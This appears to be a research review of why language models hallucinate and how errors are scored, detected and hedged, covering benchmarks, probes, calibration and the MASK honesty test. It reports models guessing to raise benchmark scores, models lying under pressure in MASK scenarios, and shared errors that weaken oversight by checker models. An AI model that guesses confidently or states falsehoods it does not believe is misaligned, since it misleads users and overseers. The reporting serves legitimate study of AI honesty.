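The fraction is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, $\delta$, is a simple kind of calibration error. It compares how much probability the model and the training text each give to the statements the model rates as likely. Ordinary training should keep $\delta$ small, for much the same reason Nakkiran and colleagues give for their measure.

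Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts the way it can work out a new word's spelling from other words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

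A base model that never made things up would have to be badly calibrated, at least in the sense of $\delta$. So for base models, better calibration and fewer hallucinations are different goals. Scale helps with errors that follow a pattern, such as spelling and unclosed brackets, but some facts will always be too rare to learn.

Hallucination is still not inevitable in an assistant, because an assistant can decline to answer. OpenAI gives the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This program never hallucinates, although it is not very capable.

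OpenAI goes further in its article about the paper and argues that a small model may find it easier to know its limits. A model that knows no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. That is a good argument against the idea that only very large models can avoid hallucinating. It also suggests that a model can get worse at recognizing its limits as it learns, because partial knowledge gives it more chances to be wrong. But the example is an easy case. Models know something about most questions people ask, and on those questions Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models judged their own answers better.

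### Why assistants go on guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but the paper's second argument is that the field rewards guessing instead. On most tests a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model therefore raises its expected score by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right, even a 1-in-365 chance at a birthday. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave some, though its grading guide might still favour a fluent answer with mistakes over "I don't know".

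Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $k$ points, while a right answer still earns one and declining earns zero. A model that is right with probability $q$ can expect

$$q - k(1-q)$$

points from answering. This is more than zero, the score for declining, only when

$$q > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, $k$ is 1 and the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident, which maximises AA-Omniscience's net score. If an error loses half a point, the penalty that Jackson and colleagues considered, the cutoff falls to one in three. With no penalty, the cutoff is zero.

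OpenAI proposes choosing the confidence cutoff $t$ first, then setting the penalty for a wrong answer at $t/(1-t)$ and stating both in the test's instructions. A 90% cutoff needs a penalty of 9 points, and a 75% cutoff needs 3 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula). The researchers want this scoring used in the main tests that companies compete on, such as the coding benchmark SWE-bench, because a few extra hallucination tests won't outweigh hundreds of others that reward guessing.

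Changing the cutoff alone can move the hallucination rate across almost its whole range. For example, a perfectly calibrated model facing 100 questions might be 90% confident on 30, 40% confident on another 30 and 10% confident on the remaining 40.

| When the model answers | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score with half a point off for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
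| Always | 43 | 57 | 0 | 100% | −14 | 14.5 |
| Above one in three | 39 | 21 | 40 | 34% | 18 | 28.5 |
| Above 50% | 27 | 3 | 70 | 4% | 24 | 25.5 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. The best row depends on how bad a wrong answer is, and the AA-Omniscience prompt specifies only that a wrong answer is worse than an admission of ignorance, not how much worse. Two equally capable models could interpret that instruction differently and have very different hallucination rates. OpenAI argues more generally that no single model will be best for everyone when the penalty isn't stated.

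The theory fits the behaviour of current models well, but it is weaker as an explanation of how they came to behave that way. Developers don't train on leaderboards, at least not openly, and the paper infers the effect of scoring from incentives rather than measuring it. Experiments on reasoning models come closer to a direct test.

### Reasoning models and the questions nobody can answer

The best-known case of hallucination rising with capability is in OpenAI's April 2025 system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly, up from 47% for the earlier o1, but it also answered 33% wrongly, up from 16%. By the same calculation as for GPT-4.5, o1 gave a wrong answer to 30% of the questions it didn't get right, and o3 to 80%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, which led to both more correct claims and more false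 ones.

That was a feature of those models' behavior, and OpenAI changed it within months. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. By AA-Omniscience's definition, the hallucination rate fell from 99% to 33% with almost no change in accuracy.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider set of cases in which a model should hold back. The team, at Meta, collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no proper answer. Some rest on a false premise, some are about things nobody knows, and some leave out a vital detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. Some of the maths questions are ordinary word problems with everything before the final question deleted. The team used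 a small language model to judge whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well, averaged over the datasets. More accurate models abstained more on maths problems with missing information, but less on questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained.

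Reasoning made things worse. The team compared two reasoning models, a distilled version of DeepSeek R1 and s1.1, with the ordinary assistants that their developers had started from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on maths and science questions, which are what reasoning models train on. Letting s1.1 think for longer raised its accuracy, while its abstention either stayed flat or got worse. (For OpenAI's o1 the effect of more thinking was mixed.)

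The researchers also tracked abstention through the training of Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. Training on good answers and on people's preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing details. Abstention then dropped after reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. This is roughly what OpenAI's argument predicts, since a checker that rewards only right answers never rewards "this question can't be answered". Preference training can also affect calibration and abstention differently. It harmed calibration in the Mistral models that Nakkiran and colleagues studied, but made the Tülu 3 models more willing to decline.

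Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that models have a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty, but some of their own results point the other way. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a problem and then gave a definite answer anyway. A system prompt describing when to abstain made both reasoning and non-reasoning models abstain more often, without making them decline many more answerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models recognize internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. If that's right, much of the failure comes from how models have learned to act on their doubts. Still, no prompt brought abstention close to perfect. The models in AbstentionBench are also old, so the finding that scale had no effect may not hold for the latest ones.

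### Two models that know about the same amount

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) picks people, places and other subjects at random from Wikidata, a large public database of facts. It asks a model to write about 200 words on each one and to include three particular details. An automated check first classifies each response as describing the right subject, describing something else or declining to answer. The three details are checked only in responses about the right subject.

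Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B are small open models of similar size, and each described the right subject on 38.8% of the questions. Llama declined 31.2% and made something up on 30.0%, while Gemma declined 2.5% and made something up on 58.7%.

Llama may know somewhat more than Gemma, though, because it would probably have correctly answered some of the questions it declined. These rates also count false responses out of all questions. Robertson and colleagues report that 43.6% of Llama's attempted answers and 60.2% of Gemma's were wrong at this stage, which is a smaller gap. On AA-Omniscience's definition the gap would be larger, at about 49% against 96%. The automated check agreed with human judges only 79% of the time.

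Across all 25 models, knowledge clearly increased with size and capability. When models with 8 to 32 billion parameters attempted an answer, they described the wrong thing about 55% of the time on average, compared with 12% for the commercial models. How often models declined to answer did not follow this pattern. GPT-5 declined 10% of the questions, the smaller GPT-5 mini declined 50%, and Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, declined 0.6%.

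Caution can also lead a model to decline many questions while avoiding fairly few mistakes. Claude Opus 4.1 declined 37% of the questions and GPT-4.1 almost none, yet when they did answer, they described the wrong subject about equally often, 10.3% and 10.8% of the time. As a share of all questions, GPT-4.1 made something up on about 11% and Opus on 6% to 7%. Opus may have declined more questions simply because it had learned less about these subjects than GPT-4.1.

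### Policy or ability

Much of the variation in hallucination rates seems to come from how sure a model has to be before it answers. Models with the same accuracy had hallucination rates of 64% and 81% on AA-Omniscience. Prompting affects how often a model abstains but not what it knows, and a model with a billion parameters could have the lowest hallucination rate if it abstained often enough. Developers can also change the confidence threshold for answering quickly, as OpenAI did between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini.

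But declining to answer does little good if a model can't tell which answers to withhold. Suppose gpt-5-thinking-mini would have got about 24% of SimpleQA right, like o4-mini, if it had been forced to answer every question. Declining 52% of the questions at random would have cut that to about 12%. It actually got 22% right, so on that assumption nearly all the questions it declined were ones it would have got wrong, which means it could largely tell which of its answers were likely to be wrong. This estimate depends heavily on the two models knowing the same amount, but even if the newer model could have reached 30%, random declining would have left it with about 14%.

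Gemini 4 Carbon's result is hard to explain by policy alone for the same reason. It answered 59% of very difficult questions correctly and under 5% incorrectly, so more than nine in ten of its definite answers were right. Jackson and colleagues' always-abstaining model can match Carbon's low error rate, but it answers no questions correctly.

A hallucination rate needs to be read next to accuracy, and even together they don't fully separate a model's willingness to answer from its ability to recognize its weak answers. GPT-5 may have recognized its weak answers as well as Grok 4 did and given them anyway. Testing one model several times, with a different stated penalty for errors each time, would show how many right answers it gives up for each wrong one it avoids. A model that can recognize its weak answers would give up few right ones as the penalty rose, while one that had only learned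 to answer less often would lose right and wrong answers at about the same rate. OpenAI's proposal for explicit penalties would produce this information, but AA-Omniscience doesn't, because it uses a single prompt with no stated penalty.

More capable models tend to give a smaller total share of false answers because they know more, and Robertson and colleagues found the same among models of very different sizes. But the rate at which models hallucinate when they don't know the answer shows no such trend in these results. It rose from o1 to o3 and from Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5.1, and fell sharply in Google's models. There is little evidence on whether more capable models are better at spotting bad answers, because almost every published figure also depends on the developer's choice about when the model should answer.

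## Does it become easier to detect a model's errors as models improve?

Published hallucination rates depend on how willing a developer wants its model to be to answer instead of abstaining, so they are a poor measure of how easy the model's errors are to detect. Researchers can instead have the model answer every question and test how well some signal separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this separation without requiring a cutoff. If AUROC rose reliably with capability, hallucination detection would largely be a by-product of building better models.

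Errors could become easier or harder to detect as models improve. A more capable model might also give clearer signs of which answers are unreliable. But improvement probably eliminates the most obvious mistakes first, leaving ones that are harder to detect.

### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detector is the confidence a model states, but developers have other options. One is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues published a well-known version, semantic entropy, in *Nature*, in 2024. It groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how scattered they are. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls in group $k$, the entropy is

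$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Ten answers that all give 1961 as a birth year have an entropy of 0. If five give 1961, three give 1962 and two give 1964, the entropy is about 1.03, and the system treats the answer as doubtful. This works well when a model is guessing, because guesses vary. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that this method can miss errors a model makes consistently. If most web pages give the wrong year, the model may repeat that year in all ten answers.

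Probes are small classifiers that use a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a question. Researchers record the activations for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, then train the probe to tell the two apart. Probes take little compute to run because the model doesn't have to answer the same question repeatedly, but they need access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

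The last option is to show the question and answer to another model and ask whether the answer is right. P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues tested in 2022, is the special case in which a model checks itself. Terven and colleagues trained a dedicated checker for the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B. The checker was a copy of Qwen3-14B with some extra parameters, which were trained on 8,000 of the original model's answers to trivia questions. It released an answer only if the answer's estimated chance of being right was above a cutoff.

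With the checker, the model answered 30.9% of trivia questions and got 14.5% of those wrong, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% using P(True) after recalibration. On NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, the checker beat P(True) but scored worse than declining every question would have. The scoring was strict, since at a cutoff of 85% it took almost six right answers to make up for one mistake.

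### Knowing more and knowing what you don't know

Yona and colleagues describe each model as having a knowledge boundary that separates the facts it knows from everything else. A developer can expand the boundary or make the model better at recognising where it is. Yona and colleagues argue that most of the progress on factual questions has come from expanding the boundary, and they conjecture that making models better at recognising it is inherently difficult. OpenAI's PersonQA figures fit this account, since the whole improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 came from greater knowledge.

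Their main evidence is a review of published AUROC values, which mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. In a study of medical questions, the best result for GPT-4 was also 0.79, and detection on biographies written by GPT-4o mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72. The models are all fairly old, so the review is better evidence that detection was mediocre in 2024 than that it can't improve.

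Yona and colleagues also plot leading models' results on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of OpenAI's SimpleQA. The horizontal axis shows the share of all questions a model answers correctly, and the vertical axis shows the share of its given answers that are correct. These are equal for a model that never declines, so it sits on the diagonal. Most of the leading models were close to that line. A few declined more often and were more reliable when they did answer, but they gave fewer correct answers overall. No model was in the top right corner, which the researchers interpret as reflecting the models' inability to separate what they know from what they don't.

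The empty corner is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions and always recognises when it doesn't know an answer. It would answer only that half, get them all right and land in the middle of the top edge. It could reach the corner only by learning more facts, so the corner is empty partly because nobody had built a model that knew nearly all the answers. The space directly above each model is more informative, because the model could move there by declining only the questions it would get wrong.

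Two of their other observations are harder to dismiss. Probes trained to spot false statements often work poorly on new kinds of questions. When researchers trained models to confess their own misconduct, the models learned to admit deliberate rule-breaking but didn't get better at reporting hallucinations. Yona and colleagues infer that a model can't report an error it has no internal sign of.

### What it costs to remove errors

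The AUROC range matters because of the simulation mentioned earlier, in which cutting errors from 25% to 5% at an AUROC of 0.71 meant losing 52% of the right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They gave each answer a random confidence score from a distribution that leaned high for right answers and low for wrong ones. They then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so the loss came only from the overlap between the two distributions.

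For a cutoff $t$ between 0 and 1 on the original scores, the shares of answers that survive are

$$\text{right answers kept} = 1 - t^{1.8} \qquad\qquad \text{wrong answers kept} = (1-t)^{1.3}.$$

Out of 100 questions, 75 answers are right and 25 are wrong. To leave only five wrong answers, the cutoff has to keep 20% of the wrong ones, which gives a $t$ of about 0.71. That cutoff keeps only 46% of the right answers, so the formula gives a loss of 54%, close to the 52% in the simulated sample.

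The loss depends little on the exact distributions. Two bell curves with the same overlap give a loss of 52% at an AUROC of 0.71, 27% at 0.85 and 7% at 0.95, all close to the paper's figures.

The 5% target is a share of all the questions, including those the model declines, so it is less strict than it sounds. Per 100 questions, the filtered model gives about 36 right answers and five wrong ones, so 12% of the answers that users see are still wrong. Reducing that to 5% would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers under the paper's distributions, or about 94% with bell curves. At an AUROC of 0.71, a model that starts with 25% errors can't become reliable by declining questions unless it declines nearly all of them.

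That part of the argument is arithmetic and holds for any detector with this much overlap. The paper also cites other researchers' proofs that models must sometimes hallucinate, but by its account those proofs don't set a maximum AUROC. Yona and colleagues call it a conjecture that models may fundamentally lack the power to separate truth from error. They also acknowledge the opposing view that models do encode the truth internally and researchers just need better probes. They doubt that one signal of truth covers every obscure fact, but they haven't ruled it out.

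The claim about past progress fits the evidence, but Yona and colleagues don't measure how much of any particular model's improvement came from knowledge and how much from awareness.

### Correcting for accuracy

Psychologists studying how well people judge their own decisions found long ago that people who are better at a task usually get a higher AUROC, even if they are no better at self-assessment. Comparing AUROC across models raises the same problem.

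Suppose a model has to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each sentence produces some internal evidence, which is a number that averages $+d'/2$ for positive sentences and $-d'/2$ for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The model answers "positive" if the number is above zero, and its confidence is the distance from zero. The quantity $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime") measures how good it is at the task. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, its accuracy is $a = \Phi(d'/2)$, and if it uses all its evidence when judging its own answers, its AUROC is

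$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\Phi(d'/\sqrt2) - a^2}{2a(1-a)}.$$

When $d'$ is 1, the model is right 69% of the time and the AUROC is 0.66. When $d'$ is 2, accuracy is 84% and the AUROC is 0.80. When $d'$ is 3, accuracy is 93% and the AUROC is 0.90. The AUROC rises even though the model's self-assessment is perfect in all three cases, because stronger evidence leaves fewer answers uncertain.

Psychologists correct for this with meta-$d'$, which is the $d'$ that an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the real $d'$ gives the M-ratio, a measure of metacognitive efficiency, or how much of the available evidence goes into the confidence ratings. Take two invented models:

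| Model | Accuracy | $d'$ | Best possible AUROC | Actual AUROC | Meta-$d'$ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 69% | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Q | 84% | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Q has the higher AUROC, so its errors are easier to detect in practice and a user would prefer it. But Q wastes a quarter of the information it could use to judge its own answers, while P wastes none. A funder who wants to know whether self-assessment has improved should look at the M-ratio.

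*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) reports M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the". Each model made at least 10,000 judgments per task. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models left some evidence unused.

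AUROC mostly followed how well the models did the tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.9 between AUROC and $d'$. In one comparison, Mistral on the speech-or-writing task had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on the positive-or-negative task.

On the deleted-word task, GPT-5's $d'$ was more than twice that of the other two models, but the researchers considered its advantage in M-ratio too small to be meaningful. On the positive-or-negative task, Mistral's M-ratio was about the same as GPT-5's. Being much better at a task didn't make GPT-5 much better at judging its answers, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

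The M-ratio suits questions with two possible answers. Most factual questions have thousands, and Cacioli shows that treating them as two-choice questions pushes the ratio towards 1 whatever the model does. In a study of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, he instead measured how much knowing a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. Zero means the confidence is uninformative, and higher values mean it is more informative.

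Gemma 2 9B was the most accurate of the four models but had the least informative confidence, at 0.15, while the base version of Llama 3 8B was the least accurate and had the most informative confidence, at 0.30. When Cacioli kept only the half of the trivia answers with the highest confidence, Llama's accuracy rose from 48% to 74%, while Gemma's rose less, from 63% to 80%. The link between accuracy and how informative a model's confidence was disappeared on his other set of questions.

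### Newer generations of the same model

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) covers far more models. Cacioli asked 33 models 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and had them state their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. AUROC ranged from 0.498, no better than chance, for the tiny Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The models in between don't follow the trend those two suggest. GPT-5.4 scored 0.649 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini 0.651, while OpenAI's much smaller open model gpt-oss-20B scored 0.793. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.767) scored higher than the larger but older Claude Opus 4.1 (0.708). How a model is trained seems to matter at least as much as its size, as it did for calibration.

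Cacioli also measures what Yona and colleagues only argue. An AUROC can rise because a newer model has low confidence in the errors it still makes, or because it no longer makes the confident errors that lowered the older model's score. Cacioli took the questions that the older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70 and examined the newer model's responses to them.

| Change of model | AUROC | Confident errors in the old model | Share the new model got right | Change in confidence on those still wrong |
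|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 to 0.771 | 321 | 82.6% | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 | 0.708 to 0.798 | 80 | 35.0% | −7.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 0.798 to 0.792 | 66 | 37.9% | +0.2 points |

Gemma's improvement, the largest single step, came almost entirely from greater knowledge. On questions that Gemma 4 got wrong and its predecessor had got right, Gemma 4's average confidence was still about 91. Opus 4.5, by contrast, had lower confidence in its remaining errors than Opus 4.1 had. In later Opus models, AUROC stayed flat while accuracy kept rising.

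This partly supports Yona and colleagues. Models' awareness of their errors can improve, but it did so in only one of these three steps. Opus 4.5 also became about eight points less confident on questions that the earlier model got wrong and it got right, so it may mostly have become better at noticing which questions are hard.

This is one test by one independent researcher, who asked for confidence in one way. On a separate test in which 20 of the models could keep or withdraw each answer, their AUROC was uncorrelated with their AUROC on MMLU.

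Asking for confidence may not be the best way to get a model's self-assessment. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate several things, including how much effort each question had taken and how able they were to answer it. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. Using each model's best single rating instead of its confidence raised AUROC by seven to ten points on average. Choosing the best rating after the fact slightly inflates this gain, but such a large gain without any change to the models suggests that their errors are more detectable than their stated confidence indicates.

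### Probes in larger models

The clearest evidence that detection improves with scale comes from methods that use the model's internals. *Grad Detect* (2026) uses gradients, which describe how a model's parameters would have to change to make an answer more likely. It compares the gradient for a new answer with typical gradients for right and wrong ones. Within every model family in the study, detection improved with each increase in size. AUROC was 0.78–0.82 at around one billion parameters and 0.83–0.86 at seven to twelve billion.

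*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for questions that have no answer. The researchers measured how much more strongly ten models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, leaned towards answering than declining just before writing their first word. This signal separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, and it generally worked better in larger models of the same family. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small classifier that read the relevant parts of the network made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often.

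However, recognizing that a question is unanswerable is different from recognizing that an answer is wrong. Noticing that a passage doesn't contain the requested date is probably easier than noticing that a remembered date is wrong.

A third result shows no steady trend with model size. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested probes for mistakes in written-out reasoning. The AUROC was about 0.95 for a 3-billion-parameter model, 0.67 at 7 billion, 0.76 at 14 billion and 0.98 at 72 billion. The paper suggests that the dip comes from how the middle-sized models were trained. Testing only the two smallest models would have suggested that detection gets much worse with scale.

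Much of the probes' success may also come from recognising hard problems. To test this, the researchers had models attempt the same problem five times and compared the error scores of right and wrong attempts. The wrong attempts scored higher by 0.55 to 0.83 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65 to 0.72 if the scores are roughly bell-shaped. So the probes do detect something about the particular attempt, but far less than the headline figures suggest.

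High AUROC values for probes are no longer rare. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports 0.94 to 0.96 for simple probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. That range includes the 0.95 that Yona and colleagues called far above anything reported for knowledge-heavy questions. But those figures come from the best layer for each model and dataset, and a probe that does well on one dataset may fail on another.

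Probes seem to get modestly better at detecting errors as models within a family get larger, at least among small and medium models. None of these trends is adjusted for model accuracy, and the two-choice example shows that higher accuracy alone can add several points of AUROC.

### Agreement among answers

There is much less evidence on how scale affects agreement-based detectors. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested several on small models that run on a phone or laptop. On a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.69, while a crude check for word overlap between the sampled answers reached 0.84. The model answered only 6% of the 200 questions correctly, so each AUROC depends on about a dozen correct answers and the ranking could easily be due to chance. The 0.79 average for semantic entropy comes from other models and questions, so comparing it with the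 0.69 here doesn't show how scale affects the method.

This kind of detector may get worse as models improve. Agreement reveals errors only if a model varies its answers when it's guessing, and rewarding correct answers can make a model give the same answer every time, even when it's guessing. As models gain knowledge, they should also stop making random guesses before they lose the misconceptions they picked up from training text, which they tend to repeat consistently. Neither effect follows from size itself, and a developer could avoid the first by changing the training. But without evidence to the contrary, it's safer to expect the detector's performance to stay flat or fall than to rise.

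### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A stronger second model should be a better checker, though the gains so far look small on at least one hard task. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without, and scored how often a model judged both notes correctly. Random guessing would score 25%, and 13 of the 15 models did worse. Among the Qwen models, the score went from 17% at 4 billion parameters to 12% at 8 billion and 28% at 32 billion. Llama improved from 10% at 3 billion to 20% at 70 billion, still below chance.

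A checker can also miss errors because it shares the first model's misconceptions. This is quite likely, since developers train their models on much of the same text. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which has models judge other models' answers, raises this concern.

When two models share a larger fraction of their errors, comparing their answers catches a smaller fraction of them. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and a system flags any question on which they disagree. If they give the same wrong answer to 10 questions, the system catches half of the first model's errors and misses 10. If their successors each get only 5 questions wrong but give the same wrong answer to 4 of them, the system catches one error in five and misses 4.

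Detection has got much worse in this example, yet the user sees fewer false answers. Whether real models follow this path depends on how quickly their shared mistakes disappear compared with their separate ones. If the most capable models make increasingly similar errors, a second model becomes a less useful check when its answers are most convincing. Pairing models from different developers should help only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

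When one model checks another, the results on clinical notes suggest that the checker improves slowly and unevenly as it gets larger, if the task stays the same. In practice the task gets harder, because the checker has to judge answers from a stronger model, and errors that both models make could cancel the improvement.

### Fewer errors to find

A more capable model can reach a given error rate by withholding fewer correct answers, even if its errors are no easier to detect. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.71 and its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. A model that gets 25% of questions wrong must withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut wrong answers to 5% of all questions. A model that starts at 10% must withhold about 22%, because it has fewer errors to remove.

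The same trend makes detection harder to measure. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested models on a small set of 108 medical questions. GPT-5.5 got them all right, so its AUROC was undefined. Among the weaker models, AUROC didn't consistently rise with capability. GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.87, while the larger GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.79. Researchers need harder questions to track detection in the best models, but changing the questions can affect AUROC as much as changing the model.

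A company could therefore report that fewer errors get past its detector each year without improving the detector. Yona and colleagues don't expect detection to become good enough for models to withhold their wrong answers. They would rather have models give the answer and say how unsure they are, an approach they call faithful uncertainty.

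## Can a model be honest about its uncertainty without being more capable?

Suppose someone asks a model ten times what year a small bridge opened. It answers 1931 five times, 1934 three times and 1928 twice, each time without hedging. The spread shows that the model is unsure, and a detector such as semantic entropy would detect this. But a user who asks only once gets a single confident date, which leaves out the model's own signal of uncertainty.

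A developer could fix this without teaching the model anything about bridges. The model would only have to say "I think it was 1931, but I'm not sure".

Models may often have a better signal of their uncertainty than their stated confidence. In self-rating tests by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, models' stated confidence was persistently too optimistic, while their ratings of effort were less so and more stable across model sizes. The researchers take no position on whether such ratings come from genuine self-monitoring.

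### Matching words to internal doubt

Faithful uncertainty, as Yona and colleagues define it, means that the doubt a model expresses matches its internal uncertainty about that particular answer. To measure it, they take an assertion $A$, sample $k$ answers to the same question and count how many contradict it:

$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of sampled answers that contradict } A}{k}.$$

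For 1931, five of the ten answers conflict, so the model's confidence is 0.5. They then estimate decisiveness, $\text{dec}(A)$, which is the probability that a reader would give to the assertion from its wording alone. In practice another language model makes this estimate. The faithfulness of a response is

$$1 - \text{average of } \lvert \text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)\rvert \text{ over its assertions}.$$

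If readers take "The bridge opened in 1931" to be 95% certain, that response scores 0.55. If they take "I think it was 1931, but I'm not sure" to be 55% certain, it scores 0.95. Calculating either score doesn't require knowing when the bridge opened.

This makes faithful uncertainty an easier goal than knowing when one is wrong. A model can catch its errors only if it can tell which of its answers are true, and it may not have the information to do so. Faithfulness only requires its words to match its own tendencies, which can in principle be computed from its parameters. "I am confident" then means that the model would probably give the same answer again.

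Hedging also gives the user the correct answers that a model that abstains would have withheld, though the user still has to find out which answers are correct.

### Confident mistakes

Hedging can't help when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Yona and colleagues call these errors honest mistakes and see learning more facts as the only remedy. They don't estimate what share of errors are honest mistakes, and the share must vary a lot between models.

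The calibrated model that Yona and colleagues simulated is one extreme. About 3% of its wrong answers would have a confidence of 90% or more, and about 26% would have 80% or more, so a faithful model would hedge at least a little on nearly all of its errors. At the other extreme is a model that has been rewarded for right answers until it gives the same answer to a question every time. It can sound certain about everything and still be faithful, so every one of its errors is an honest mistake. Post-training often pushes models in this direction, which is why Yona and colleagues list preserving the base model's uncertainty as an open problem.

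### How faithfully models hedge now

The raw faithfulness score favors models with high internal confidence. A model with an average internal confidence of 0.9 would score 0.9 by always sounding certain. Researchers therefore use a corrected score, cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation), which gives every level of confidence equal weight, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. According to Yona and colleagues, leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so their hedges are only weakly related to their internal confidence.

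The paper describes 0.5 as the score of a model whose hedging is unrelated to its confidence, but some such models would score higher. A model that sounded 50% sure of everything would score 0.75 on the published formula, because the gap between 0.5 and its confidence would range from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25. That is higher than the leading models' scores, even though its hedges would be useless for telling one answer from another. Scores below 0.75 are therefore hard to interpret without a comparison to constant hedging.

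Training may help. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a training set of faithfully hedged responses, built with a published mapping between phrases such as "possibly" and ranges of probability. Fine-tuning on these responses is meant to make a model hedge this way by default. Yona and colleagues call this line of work promising but point out that the training examples are fixed while the model's knowledge changes, so an "I'm not sure" attached to a fact the model has since learned teaches it to express doubt about something it knows. A model could also learn to hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure name, rather than when it is actually uncertain.

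In two studies, reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models did. Since reasoning has often increased hallucination, this suggests that models can get better at reporting doubt without making fewer factual errors.

### Lying under pressure

Several members of the safetywashing team, including its first author, later built an honesty test designed not to reward knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes, made to get someone to accept it as true. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. In its 1,500 human-written scenarios, a false statement would serve some other aim, such as making a grant proposal or a press statement look better.

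Each scenario concerns one checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The researchers first establish what the model believes by asking about the fact in a neutral way three times. For yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If all the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The model also gets the pressure prompt, in a separate conversation. Another language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares them. (In one type of scenario the prompt itself supplies the fact, so there is no need to ask.)

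A model is honest if its statement matches its belief, and accurate if its belief matches the truth. A model that wrongly believes the rate was 9% and writes 9% in a press release is honest but inaccurate. If it believes the rate was 11.4% and writes 4%, it has lied, even if its belief is accurate. A model that avoids committing itself under pressure, or that has no consistent belief, doesn't count as lying. The automatic procedure agreed with the team's hand labels 86.4% of the time on 150 examples.

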